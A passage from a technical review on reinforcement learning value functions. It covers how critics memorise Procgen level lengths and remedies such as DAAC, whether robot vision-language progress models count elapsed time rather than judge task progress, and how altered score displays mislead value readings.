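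The judges' mistakes are stronger evidence for the second point. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task as complete. On a harder set of 284 runs, where many failures looked like successes in the record, average accuracy fell to 52%. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 89.7% to 69.7%, about what a judge would score by rejecting every run. Failures visible mainly on the screen were harder to catch than mistakes in planning or reasoning, which often showed in the text.

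Another approach is to check the result directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program inspects the computer after the agent has finished, and the reward is the fraction of checks passed. *VeriCUA* (2026) argues that a judge should gather evidence from the computer itself, because recorded screens can miss part of its state. Such checks take more work because programmers usually have to write them for each task.

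Tests can also be wrong or uninformative. Jain and colleagues found that for most repair problems, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests could separate the top-ranked correct and incorrect repairs. Choosing repairs by tests alone solved 43.7% of problems, about the same as the judge that didn't run the code. Using the judge to make a shortlist and the tests to help choose from it raised this to 51%. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of problems.

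## Can a value function infer the remaining time when no clock is shown?

A network that has trained on the same level many times can recognise the scenery and estimate how many steps are left, even when the score and timer are covered. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that training encourages this, because predicting value requires more information than choosing an action.

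The main experiments use Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels. The agents train on 200 levels of a game and then play levels they have never seen. Their only input is a small image of the game.

### Two levels of Ninja

In the game Ninja, the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that is always to its right, and nothing otherwise. Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels that open with equivalent scenes, one on a black background and the other on a blue one. The right action in both is to move right. A PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one, and the paper's discount factor is 0.999, so the values of the two opening scenes are

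black level: 10 × 0.999^24 ≈ 9.76
blue level: 10 × 0.999^50 ≈ 9.51

The gap is small because the discounting is weak. With γ = 0.99, the values would be 7.86 and 6.05. The gap would also be larger if the agent failed more often in the longer level.

The opening image shows only part of the level, not where it ends. A critic can still predict both values correctly if it learns that this black background belongs to a short level. The background is a spurious cue, like the clouds in Sonic. Predicting value and choosing actions require different information, which Raileanu and Fergus call the policy-value representation asymmetry. This matters most when the actor and critic share a network, because the policy may then learn what to do in each training level instead of how to play the game.

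### Evidence that networks memorise levels

Raileanu and Fergus plotted the predicted value at each step of a run through one Ninja level. The correct value rises in an almost straight line as the goal gets closer. The estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels also rose almost linearly, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. If the images showed how far away the goal was, the second agent should have been able to learn the same line.

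The plot doesn't show whether the network tracks elapsed time or the agent's place in the level, because the two rise together during a single run. The researchers favour the second explanation, since the background pattern varies slightly along a level. The published examples also come from single levels of four games: Ninja, CoinRun, Climber and Jumper.

A broader test compared the values predicted for the opening scenes of 200 training levels. If a network can't infer how long a level is, it should predict similar values for all the opening scenes. In the three games tested, these values generally varied less as the number of training levels increased, which suggests that the networks had memorised less about each level.

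In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of memorisation by training a linear classifier to identify the current level from the last layer that the actor and critic share. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing among the 200 levels. Across Procgen games and training methods, agents whose shared layer held more information about the level tended to have a larger gap between training and test scores (correlation 0.6).

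Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each game. In most games, agents trained on more levels had less accurate value estimates but better test scores. Within a single environment, more accurate value estimates usually accompany better performance, because they give the actor a better training signal. The result fits their argument but can't establish it, because adding levels both makes values harder to memorise and gives the policy more varied practice. Both trends could therefore appear even if accurate value estimates did no harm.

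### Keeping the remaining time out of the policy

The first part of Raileanu and Fergus's remedy is to train the actor and critic as separate networks. They believed this would not be enough, because the actor's training signal is too sparse and noisy for learning to interpret images. They cite *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), where fully separate networks trained much worse than a shared one. That paper's method, PPG, avoids this problem by periodically training the policy network to predict value as well.

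The second part replaces value prediction with advantage prediction. In Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), the policy network has one output for choosing an action and another for predicting that action's advantage. The algorithm calculates the advantage targets from the estimates of a separate value network.

The Ninja example shows why predicting the advantage could help. Standing still for one step delays the reward by one step, so its advantage is −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. A network can predict both well without identifying the level. But a move that ends the episode without reward has an advantage of −9.76 in the short level and −9.51 in the long one, so this advantage depends on the level's length as much as the value does. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage improves generalisation.

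The third part is an adversary, which turns DAAC into IDAAC (the I stands for "invariant"). A second network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first came earlier. The discriminator trains to get the order right. The policy network's image-processing layers train to make it unsure, by minimising

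−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D)

This loss is smallest at D = ½, when the discriminator can do no better than guess. Features that don't reveal the order of two observations can't contain a usable count of the remaining steps. The adversary acts only on the policy network, so the critic can keep any information about time.

### Results on Procgen

The table gives average scores over the 16 games after 25 million training steps, as a percentage of PPO's score. UCB-DrAC varies the training images, and PLR chooses which levels to replay. All the methods build on PPO.

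| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PLR | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC and IDAAC did best on new levels. The paper also claims the best results on training levels, but PPG did better there in its own figures. The adversary added only 1.4 points on new levels, well within the standard deviation of about 6, so almost all of the gain came from DAAC.

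Much of IDAAC's average advantage over PPO comes from two games. On new levels, it scored 18.5 in BigFish, compared with 3.7 for PPO, and 23.3 in Plunder, compared with 5.2. In the median game, its advantage was about 36%. IDAAC did not stand out in Ninja, the game that best illustrates the problem, where it scored 6.8, compared with 5.9 for PPO and 7.2 for PLR.

Two ablations, versions of DAAC with one part changed, test which parts matter. The first keeps the separate critic but trains the policy network to predict value instead of the advantage. It did worse than DAAC on new levels, so a better-trained critic doesn't explain the whole gain. The second uses a single network to predict both value and the advantage. It also generalised worse than DAAC, which suggests that adding advantage prediction doesn't undo the harm from value prediction. DAAC was substantially better than both in most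 games and about equal in CaveFlyer and Maze.

### The separate critic still tracks the remaining time

DAAC's predicted advantage showed no clear trend over an episode, but the estimates of its separate value network still rose almost linearly, as PPO's did. Raileanu and Fergus count this as a success because the critic can be accurate in training without harming the policy. The method protects the policy from memorised level lengths but leaves them in the value function, so the problem remains for anyone who uses the critic's output as a value reading.

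In another experiment, the researchers gave each of 1,000 observations from training levels ten different backgrounds and recorded how much the networks' outputs changed. The advantages predicted by the policy networks of DAAC and IDAAC generally changed less than the values predicted by PPO and PPG. But the comparison left out DAAC's separate value network, so it shows that the policy network became less sensitive to the background without testing whether the critic did.

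### Giving the critic the level's identity

Recent work accepts that value depends on the level and tells the critic which level is being played. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite failure, in which a critic can't identify the level and has to average over all of them. If the two Ninja levels are equally common, the average value of the opening scene is 9.64. The table shows how using this average affects advantages calculated from complete returns.

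| Action at the start | Critic's estimate | Advantage, short level | Advantage, long level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | Correct for each level | 0 | 0 |
| Stand still for one step | Correct for each level | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Move right | Average, 9.64 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Stand still for one step | Average, 9.64 | +0.116 | −0.135 |

With the averaged estimate, training rewards the agent for standing still in the short level and penalises it for moving right in the long one. These errors cancel on average because they shift every action in a level by the same amount. Liu and colleagues prove for a simplified problem that training with either critic eventually reaches the same best policy. But each update uses only a few samples, so the averaged critic can make learning slower and less steady. Bootstrapping reduces the error in this example because the estimate for the next state is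 off by a similar amount, but it does not remove the error in general.

One remedy is to give the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary index number for the current level. The first design adjusts the critic's features separately for each level, and the second gives each level its own output. On 600 unseen levels of each Procgen game, agents trained with the first design scored 21.2% more on average than agents trained with an ordinary critic, and agents trained with the second scored 40.8% more. The second design improved the average score in 14 of the 16 games, including a rise from 3.39 to 4.39 in Ninja.

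These gains start from a low baseline. In StarPilot, the agent with the ordinary critic scored 8.0 and the agent with the second design scored 13.1, while plain PPO scored 24.9 in Raileanu and Fergus's tests. The training set-ups may differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but it is uncertain whether the method would help a well-tuned agent as much.

In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, giving the level index to the actor as well as the critic caused both training and test scores to collapse. This supports withholding the level's identity from the policy, although overfitting alone would not explain the drop in training scores. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) makes the related argument that, for linear models, a critic that receives the full state avoids the errors caused by state aliasing, where different states look the same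 to the agent.

A critic of this kind is even less suited to estimating value after training, because it has no index, and therefore no learned adjustment or output, for a level it has never seen. Liu and colleagues discard the critic at deployment.

### What the separation changes

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested whether separate actor and critic networks specialise in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, an agent on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The right action depends only on the current part, while the value depends on how many parts are left to inspect. Features that are ideal for predicting value would not be enough to choose the right action.

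They then measured the information in the features of PPO agents on Procgen. As the asymmetry argument predicts, the separate actor's features held 20% less information about which level the agent was in than a shared network's features did, and the separate critic's held 35% more.

Separate networks improved both training and test scores without any added task, although Raileanu and Fergus had expected separation alone to fail. Adding advantage prediction to the actor made no noticeable difference, which casts doubt on that part of their remedy.

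The actor's features also held 37% more information about value after the separation, even though the actor was no longer trained to predict it. The separate critic still seems to influence the actor through the experience the agent collects, because the critic's estimates shape the policy, which then visits situations whose images reveal more about value. The fraction of this information that the actor extracted did not change significantly.

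The study also helps explain why PPG does well even though it trains its policy network to predict value. It does this training on much larger and more varied batches of data than PPO uses. When the researchers varied the batch size, performance improved only with large, diverse batches. They conclude that information about value helps the actor when it holds across levels. On this account, the harm comes from the part of value specific to individual levels.

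### Disputes about the remedy

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, agree that value networks memorise but dispute the need to separate them from the policy network. Their method, DCPG, keeps a shared network and updates the value estimate less often, using more data each time. They compared it with earlier methods on new Procgen levels, and each method kept the same settings across all games. DAAC scored 136.7% of PPO's result, PPG 160.3% and DCPG 184.5%.

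This reverses the earlier ranking of DAAC and PPG. Moon and colleagues say that the original DAAC results used different settings for each game, whereas Raileanu and Fergus describe using the single group of settings that worked best overall. Whatever the reason, DAAC scored 20.7 on Plunder in the original paper but 5.6 in the new test. DCPG's success shows that a shared network can generalise well if its value training discourages memorisation.

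Moon and colleagues also report that memorisation gets worse as the number of training levels increases. This seems to contradict Raileanu and Fergus, but both findings could be right. Moon and colleagues studied up to 200 levels and measured whether an update that improves the estimate for one state also helps with others. With a fixed amount of training, each added level leaves less experience of the rest. Raileanu and Fergus studied 200 levels or more and measured how much the estimates differed between levels.

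Value training could also harm a shared network for a reason unrelated to the remaining time, so the harm could appear even if every level had the same length. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that bootstrapping fits the abrupt changes in a value function first, which produces features that carry over poorly from one state to another.

More recent evidence from robotics is suggestive but doesn't distinguish between these explanations. *WCM* (2026) replaced the critic's output with zero while training a robot policy that works from images and instructions. This policy did better in unfamiliar conditions than one trained with a normal critic, when the two were matched for performance in familiar conditions. The researchers suspect that the normal critic had overfitted, but the test doesn't show what that critic had memorised. Other papers have adopted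 the original method, DAAC, including *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026), which uses it because of the asymmetry argument.

### Where hiding the time does not help

Raileanu and Fergus expect their approach to help most in tasks with a goal, a partial view of the environment and levels of varying length. They caution that ignoring the number of remaining steps won't suit every problem. In a task with a real deadline, for example, the policy needs that information, and the adversary would remove it.

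Maze and Heist, two games in which the agent navigates a maze, show another limit. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) note that methods such as IDAAC barely improved on PPO in these games, because the right route depends on the particular maze. They also trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random player on new ones. The researchers think the agent identified each maze by which of its moves succeeded. Removing the scenery from the image therefore doesn't prevent a network with memory from recognising a level.

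Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, reports that an agent acting at random scored 3.15 on new levels of Heist, which adds a reason for caution about small differences in Procgen scores. If the two test set-ups are comparable, IDAAC's score of 3.5 in the same game is hardly better than chance, even though it is a full point above PPO's 2.5.

How an agent picks its actions during testing can matter even more. In the game Miner, Keshari's trained agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. DAAC's published code samples actions only because the test program never overrides a default setting. The published scores therefore measure a policy together with a rule for choosing actions from it, though this doesn't make them wrong.

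## Do robot value models judge progress or count elapsed time?

In the Procgen experiments, networks that recognised a level could infer how many steps were left in it. Robotic value models are even more prone to this problem because their training labels often measure time. These models take an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and video frames of a robot at work, and output a number for how far the robot has progressed. Engineers use these numbers to discard poor demonstrations, reward robots during reinforcement learning, and choose between candidate actions. Many of the models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input.

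### Labels made from time

Few robot videos come with a reward for every frame, so researchers usually derive labels from the recording itself. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, assign frame t of an expert video with T frames a progress value of t/T. *TimeRewarder* (2025) describes a network that learns from pairs of frames. For frames u and v, its target is (v − u)/(T − 1), the share of the video between them.

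In the corridor game, the clock matched the agent's position only because the agent never paused. Here the label is elapsed time by definition, so a model that can tell where a frame comes in a complete video can predict the label perfectly without looking at the cup.

In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a value model to predict the number of seconds left until the task is complete. With its sign reversed, this target is a proper value function, because if the reward is −1 per second until completion and γ = 1, the return is minus the time remaining. However, the model may predict the target by counting elapsed time instead of judging progress. When a robot drops a cup, the time remaining goes up, but a model that only counts down will report further progress.

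The choice of label also determines how a slow but correct run is treated. Suppose a robot grasps a cup after 4 seconds and sets it down after 10. In a second run, it stands still for 10 seconds and then makes exactly the same movements.

| Moment | Share of time elapsed, prompt run | Share of time elapsed, slow run | Seconds left, prompt run | Seconds left, slow run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording starts | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
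| Arm starts to move | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot grasps the cup | 0.4 | 0.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Robot sets the cup down | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two robot runs are identical except that in the slower one the arm waits before moving. If the value model's training label is the share of time elapsed, the same grasp gets a higher value in the slower run. If the label is the number of seconds left, the two runs match once the arm moves. Both labels improve during the wait, although nothing in the scene changes, so both train the model to treat standing still as progress.

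Labels based on visible events can keep a value model from counting elapsed time as progress. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes ProcVLM, a model whose training labels give each subtask a share of the total progress and spread that share according to how much the picture changes. A motionless wait should then add almost no progress.

### Shuffling the frames

Ma and colleagues' method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), involves no training. It gives a general-purpose VLM 30 frames from a video and asks for a completion percentage for each. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot did, so GVL shuffles them. It still tells the model which frame came first, because many videos look just as plausible backwards.

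The researchers put the estimates back in time order and calculate the Value-Order Correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames. A VOC of 1 means the estimates rise throughout, 0 means no consistent trend, and −1 means they fall throughout. On a robot dataset called RT-1, GVL's average VOC was 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the VLM saw one frame at a time.

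Shuffling also made the estimates useful for detecting failures. A failed run often contains repeated attempts that look alike, so a model that relies on the pictures can't recover their order. Ma and colleagues classified simulated runs as successful if their VOC was above 0.5, and were right 71% of the time. A VLM asked directly whether the robot had succeeded was right 62% of the time. Without shuffling, successful and failed runs had largely the same VOC scores.

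The meaning of a VOC score therefore depends on whether the model received the frames shuffled or in order. A high score on shuffled frames must come from something in the pictures, but a model can score 1 on ordered frames just by counting them.

But shuffling makes the task harder. On 250 difficult two-armed tasks, GVL's median VOC was only 0.12, rising to 0.37 when the model was first given a worked example. GVL also does worse with smaller models. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) ran it on 33 robot datasets and found an average VOC of 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.22 and −0.02 with the open models Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B, respectively.

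### Three shortcuts in training

RynnValue applies similar ideas during training. It trains on more than 7,000 hours of robot and human video, divided into about 3 million clips with instructions. For each clip, the model receives eight frames and predicts the seconds left at each frame and the signed time between neighbouring frames. Huang and colleagues identify three ways the model could make these predictions without judging the task, and block each one.

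Evenly spaced frames give the model one shortcut. If the frames are 2 seconds apart and the last shows the finished task, the correct answers are 14, 12, 10 and so on down to 0. The model can learn this pattern instead of using what the frames show, so the researchers sample frames at irregular intervals.

A frame's place in the sequence is another clue, since later frames normally have less time left. The researchers shuffle the frames in half of the training sequences. The other half move mostly forwards but jump back with a probability of 0.3 at each step.

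The model can also extrapolate from its own earlier estimates. It computes each estimate at a few extra inputs placed after the frame. Ordinary attention, through which one part of the input draws on another, would let the model continue the trend in those estimates without using the new frame. Value-isolation attention blocks the connections to earlier estimates during training.

To test each measure, the researchers trained versions of the model without that measure and had them rank runs of the same task that people had graded as failed, suboptimal or successful. The score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A pure clock would score 0 because it would give the last frame of every run the same value.

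| Version of RynnValue | Shortcut left open | Average τ on six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 0.704 |
| Without value isolation | Extrapolating from earlier estimates | 0.611 |
| Evenly spaced frames | Regular intervals | 0.207 |
| Frames always in order | Place in the sequence | 0.159 |

The model lost most of its ability to rank runs when either of the last two shortcuts was left open, even with the other measures in place. The table gives a single result for each version, so the smaller loss from removing value isolation is less certain. The choice of label mattered less than frame order or spacing. A version trained to predict the share of the episode completed, rather than the seconds left, scored 0.667.

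These restrictions apply only during training. In use, RynnValue receives its frames in order, and its later estimates can draw on the earlier ones. Removing value isolation at this stage raised the score from 0.646 to 0.704. Huang and colleagues caution that this test uses only the estimate for the last frame, so it doesn't show that the estimates for earlier frames improved.

### Keeping the frames in order

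Other methods leave the video in order. Chen and colleagues' TOPReward gives a VLM the video up to a given moment, along with a statement that the video shows a robot completing the instructed task, and prompts the VLM to judge whether the statement is true. The score is the log-probability of the answer "True". Repeating this with longer and longer portions of the video gives a progress curve. The method requires no robot training.

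With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward's average VOC on the 33 datasets was 0.87, compared with 0.22 for GVL. The comparison favours TOPReward because it scores successively longer portions of each video, so a model could reach a VOC of 1 by responding to length alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that VOC measures only ordering, and report that position in time does not fully explain the scores.

*ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated checking instead of shuffling. One agent watches the video and proposes a timeline of events, such as grasping the knob or turning off the burner. A second agent rechecks the relevant frames, corrects the timeline, and gives each frame a progress estimate. Failed attempts add no progress, and setbacks lower the estimate.

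The researchers tested this on 500 simulated videos in which the robot moves one of two objects. Each video appears once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction to move the other object, which the gripper never approaches. Progress should rise in the first case and stay low in the second. The table also shows the scores a pure clock would get if it rose from 0 to 1 in every video.

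| Method | VOC, correct instruction | Share of time without false progress, wrong instruction | Final progress when correct minus peak when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure clock | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ARS, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.995 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| Single GVL-style prompt, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.637 | 0.900 | 0.354 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.945 | 0.383 | 0.756 |
| Robometer | 0.983 | 0.240 | 0.366 |
| R²VLM | 0.916 | 0.184 | −0.050 |

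R²VLM and Robometer, two models trained to estimate progress, score close to the clock in the first two columns. This doesn't prove that they count time, because a model that follows the robot's movements but ignores the instruction would produce the same pattern.

ARS had the best score in every column except VOC, where the clock was perfect, even though ARS's agents watch the video in normal order. A model therefore doesn't need shuffled frames to avoid crediting false progress, if it examines the evidence closely enough. The gap between ARS and the single GVL-style prompt doesn't measure the effect of frame order, since ARS also adds repeated inspection and a second agent. This checking takes about 25 model calls per video on average for longer tasks. ARS also uses later frames to interpret earlier ones, so it suits recorded data better than a robot that needs a reward immediately.

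### Playing the video backwards

RoboValue tests more directly whether a model tracks task progress or elapsed time. It plays a successful run forwards and then backwards as one continuous video, so time keeps advancing while the robot appears to undo its work in the second half. Its measure, Cycle-VOC, averages two rank correlations, one with rising progress in the forward half and one with falling progress in the reverse half.

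A run with five recorded states shows how this works. The turning point belongs to both halves.

| Playback step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pure clock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Model that follows the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model that stays at "finished" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

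For n values without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. In the forward half, the clock's ranks match the order of the states, so every d is 0 and ρ = 1. In the reverse half, its ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 where the correct ones are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The squared differences add up to 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40, and ρ = 1 − 240/120 = −1. The clock's Cycle-VOC is therefore 0, although its ordinary VOC is a perfect 1.

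The model that follows the task scores 1 on both halves. The third model scores 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, because RoboValue assigns 0 to a half in which the model's values are constant, so its Cycle-VOC is 0.5. A middling result can come from a model whose values rise to completion and then stay there.

### Scores of individual models

RoboValue covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 with real robots. Its 2,792 test trajectories include successful runs, failures, and attempts to recover from mistakes. Some use a different robot or different surroundings. The table gives results in the standard setting, averaged over simulated and real tasks, for models that received no demonstration of the task. The reverse-half scores can be calculated from the other figures because the forward half of Cycle-VOC is the ordinary VOC.

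Memory-VOC is ordinary VOC computed on long tasks in which similar scenes recur. When a robot puts four pens into a holder, for example, its gripper keeps returning to the same place, so the model has to track how many pens are already in the holder.

| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Reverse half | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure clock | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
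| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
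| RoboReward-8B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.82 | 0.39 | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.53 | −0.25 |
| VLAC-8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | −0.43 | 0.91 |
| VLAC-2B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| LIV | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

In the reverse half, the larger TOPReward model's values tend to keep rising while the robot undoes its work, even though its VOC is among the best in the table. The two RoboReward models have reverse-half scores near 0, so they behave more like the model that stays at "finished".

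A model can have a low Cycle-VOC without counting time. LIV takes one image at a time as input, so it can't use elapsed time. Its score is low because its values are only weakly related to progress in either direction.

TOPReward's result has another possible explanation. The model is asked whether the video so far shows the robot completing the task. When the reversed half begins, the video already contains a complete successful run, so "True" is still a defensible answer. The larger TOPReward model also responds to the instruction. In 56% of successful runs, its value rose more with the correct instruction than with any instruction borrowed from another task, which would never happen if it only counted elapsed time. With a different robot, its Cycle-VOC was 0.54 instead of 0.25.

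High scores also need careful interpretation. RynnValue's training used sequences that jump backwards, and Robometer's included rewound video, so the test resembles their training data. Liu and colleagues told GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 to lower their estimates if the robot undid completed work. These three models' scores therefore show that they can follow a reversal when told to look for one.

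Training seems to matter more than the underlying network. Robometer-4B and RoboReward-4B both build on Qwen3-VL-4B, but Robometer scores 0.89 on Cycle-VOC and RoboReward scores 0.44. Robometer was trained to estimate progress at each frame and to compare runs, while RoboReward was trained to grade whole clips on a five-point scale. Their training data also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

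Memory-VOC shows that a model can misjudge progress even when it doesn't rely on elapsed time. Robometer and RynnValue respond well to reversals but fail when similar scenes recur, which suggests that they judge mainly by how the scene looks now. But a high Memory-VOC doesn't prove that a model remembers anything, because a model that only counted elapsed time would score 1. Only GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora score above 0.8 on both Cycle-VOC and Memory-VOC.

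A model that only counts elapsed time also scores well on some measures of progress curves. RoboValue's stability measure penalises estimates that fluctuate or stay flat, and it gives a straight, rising line a perfect score. A smooth, steadily rising curve is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the task.

### Time stamps in the video

Some VLMs receive timestamps as text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model's software puts a timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" before each piece of video, which helps the model locate events. When the model estimates progress, it can read the elapsed time directly from these timestamps.

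Liu and colleagues removed these time stamps, the most explicit sign of elapsed time, when they tested TOPReward, but its values still didn't follow a reversal. TOPReward samples about two frames per second from the start of the video, so its input still grows with time. Zhang and An's robot had a similar problem, because pauses still filled its memory with frames after they removed the time stamps.

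Time stamps don't always mislead a model. *Speak When You See It* (2026) describes an assistant that watches someone carry out a task and decides when a step is complete or has gone wrong. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen3-VL model for this and found that it didn't respond to the time stamps.

They also built 931 pairs of moments from the same recordings, matched for elapsed time, with "yes" the right answer for only one moment in each pair. Guessing from elapsed time alone gives 50% accuracy on these pairs. Knowing how long each step usually takes raises this to 65% for judging completion. The fine-tuned model scored 90–92% on the completion pairs, while a version that saw only black frames scored 62–64%, so most of the model's accuracy came from the video. This task differs from scoring a robot's progress, but the same matching could be used to test robotic value models.

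### Effects on trained policies

How much a clock-like value harms a robot depends on how engineers use it. Ma and colleagues used GVL to weight the steps of human demonstrations, giving step k the weight

exp(τ(v_{k+1} − v_k))

where v is the estimated progress and τ sets the strength of the effect. If v rises by the same amount at every step, all the weights are equal and the method becomes ordinary imitation. A pure clock would add nothing here, but it wouldn't make the policy worse.

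With GVL's actual estimates, weighting improved performance on four of seven real-robot tasks, made no difference on one and worsened performance on two. The two that got worse, opening a drawer and removing gears, had the lowest VOC scores, 0.09 and 0.19. The researchers attribute this to a camera view that didn't show progress clearly. Each task had only ten trials, so the individual differences are uncertain.

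Hu and colleagues trained policies on short segments of simulated runs, keeping only those in which estimated progress rose. The runs came from a set of 4,096, of which 1,892 had failed. If the value model only counted elapsed time, its estimate would rise in every segment, so the filter would keep all of them, including the mistakes, and the result would match the first row of the table.

| Source of the progress estimate | Segments kept | Success of the trained policy |
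|---|---|---|
| None (all segments kept) | 100% | 44.2% |
| Robometer | 89.5% | 46.8% |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.0% | 43.1% |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.9% | 47.6% |
| ARS | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Simulator's internal state | 57.2% | 66.5% |

Robometer rejected only about a tenth of the segments, and the policy trained on the rest was slightly better than one trained on all of them. But rejecting more segments doesn't guarantee a better policy. ARS and the larger TOPReward model kept almost the same share, and their policies differed by 10 points. Two other models that kept less than 14% of the segments led to worse policies than training on every segment.

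Hu and colleagues found a similar benefit on a real robot that fastens three screws to a washing machine. A policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 58% of 200 trials. Adding all the robot's own recorded attempts reduced this to 50.5%, while adding only the segments that ARS selected raised it to 72%.

Huang and colleagues used value estimates as rewards for reinforcement learning on four real-robot tasks, with 20 trials per task. When the robot learned from recorded runs, policies trained with RynnValue succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% for Robometer and 22.5% for a reward that depended only on completing the task. When the robot learned by practising, the success rates were 72.5%, 52.5% and 48.8%, respectively.

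Robometer has the higher Cycle-VOC, so RynnValue's advantage probably doesn't come from handling reversals better. The two models differ in their labels, training data and sensitivity to small errors, and any of these could affect the policies.

A model that has learned not to rely on elapsed time can still give harmful estimates. Huang and colleagues used RynnValue to remove poor segments from the demonstrations for all four tasks, and the average success rate rose from 35% to 42.5%. But success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40% to 0%. They suspect that the cameras didn't show the robot's grip or the box's alignment clearly enough, so the filter discarded useful segments.

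## What does a value reading tell an observer after the cue has changed?

As with robots, the harm from a value function that relies on a displayed score depends on how people use it. Its errors are easy to calculate in the corridor game. Each of the ten cells gives one point, so "10 minus score" fits the training episodes perfectly. Suppose someone changes the score display after training but leaves the corridor as it was.

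### Four changes to the display

| Change | Position | Score shown | Value reading | Return still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Counter starts at 100 | 4 | 104 | −94 | 6 |
| Counter frozen at 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Score carried over from a finished corridor | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Score out of step with position | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Score out of step with position | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

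When the counter starts at 100, every reading is 100 too low, but the readings still fall by 1 per cell. An observer can therefore compare two moments correctly, and can adjust for the offset after watching one episode. A reading of −94 is also obviously wrong, because the corridor has no negative rewards. The other false readings in the table all lie between 0 and 10, so they look normal.

A frozen counter gives the same reading at every cell, so an observer learns nothing about progress.

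When the score carries over from a finished corridor, the reading is 0 at the start of the new one, where 10 points remain. The readings order the cells within the new corridor correctly. But the reading at its first cell is lower than the reading of 1 at the old corridor's last cell, where only one point remained.

The last two rows are worse because the less promising of the two states has the higher reading. No constant correction can fix this, and an observer who used the readings to choose between the states would choose the wrong one.

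### Agents that act without the critic

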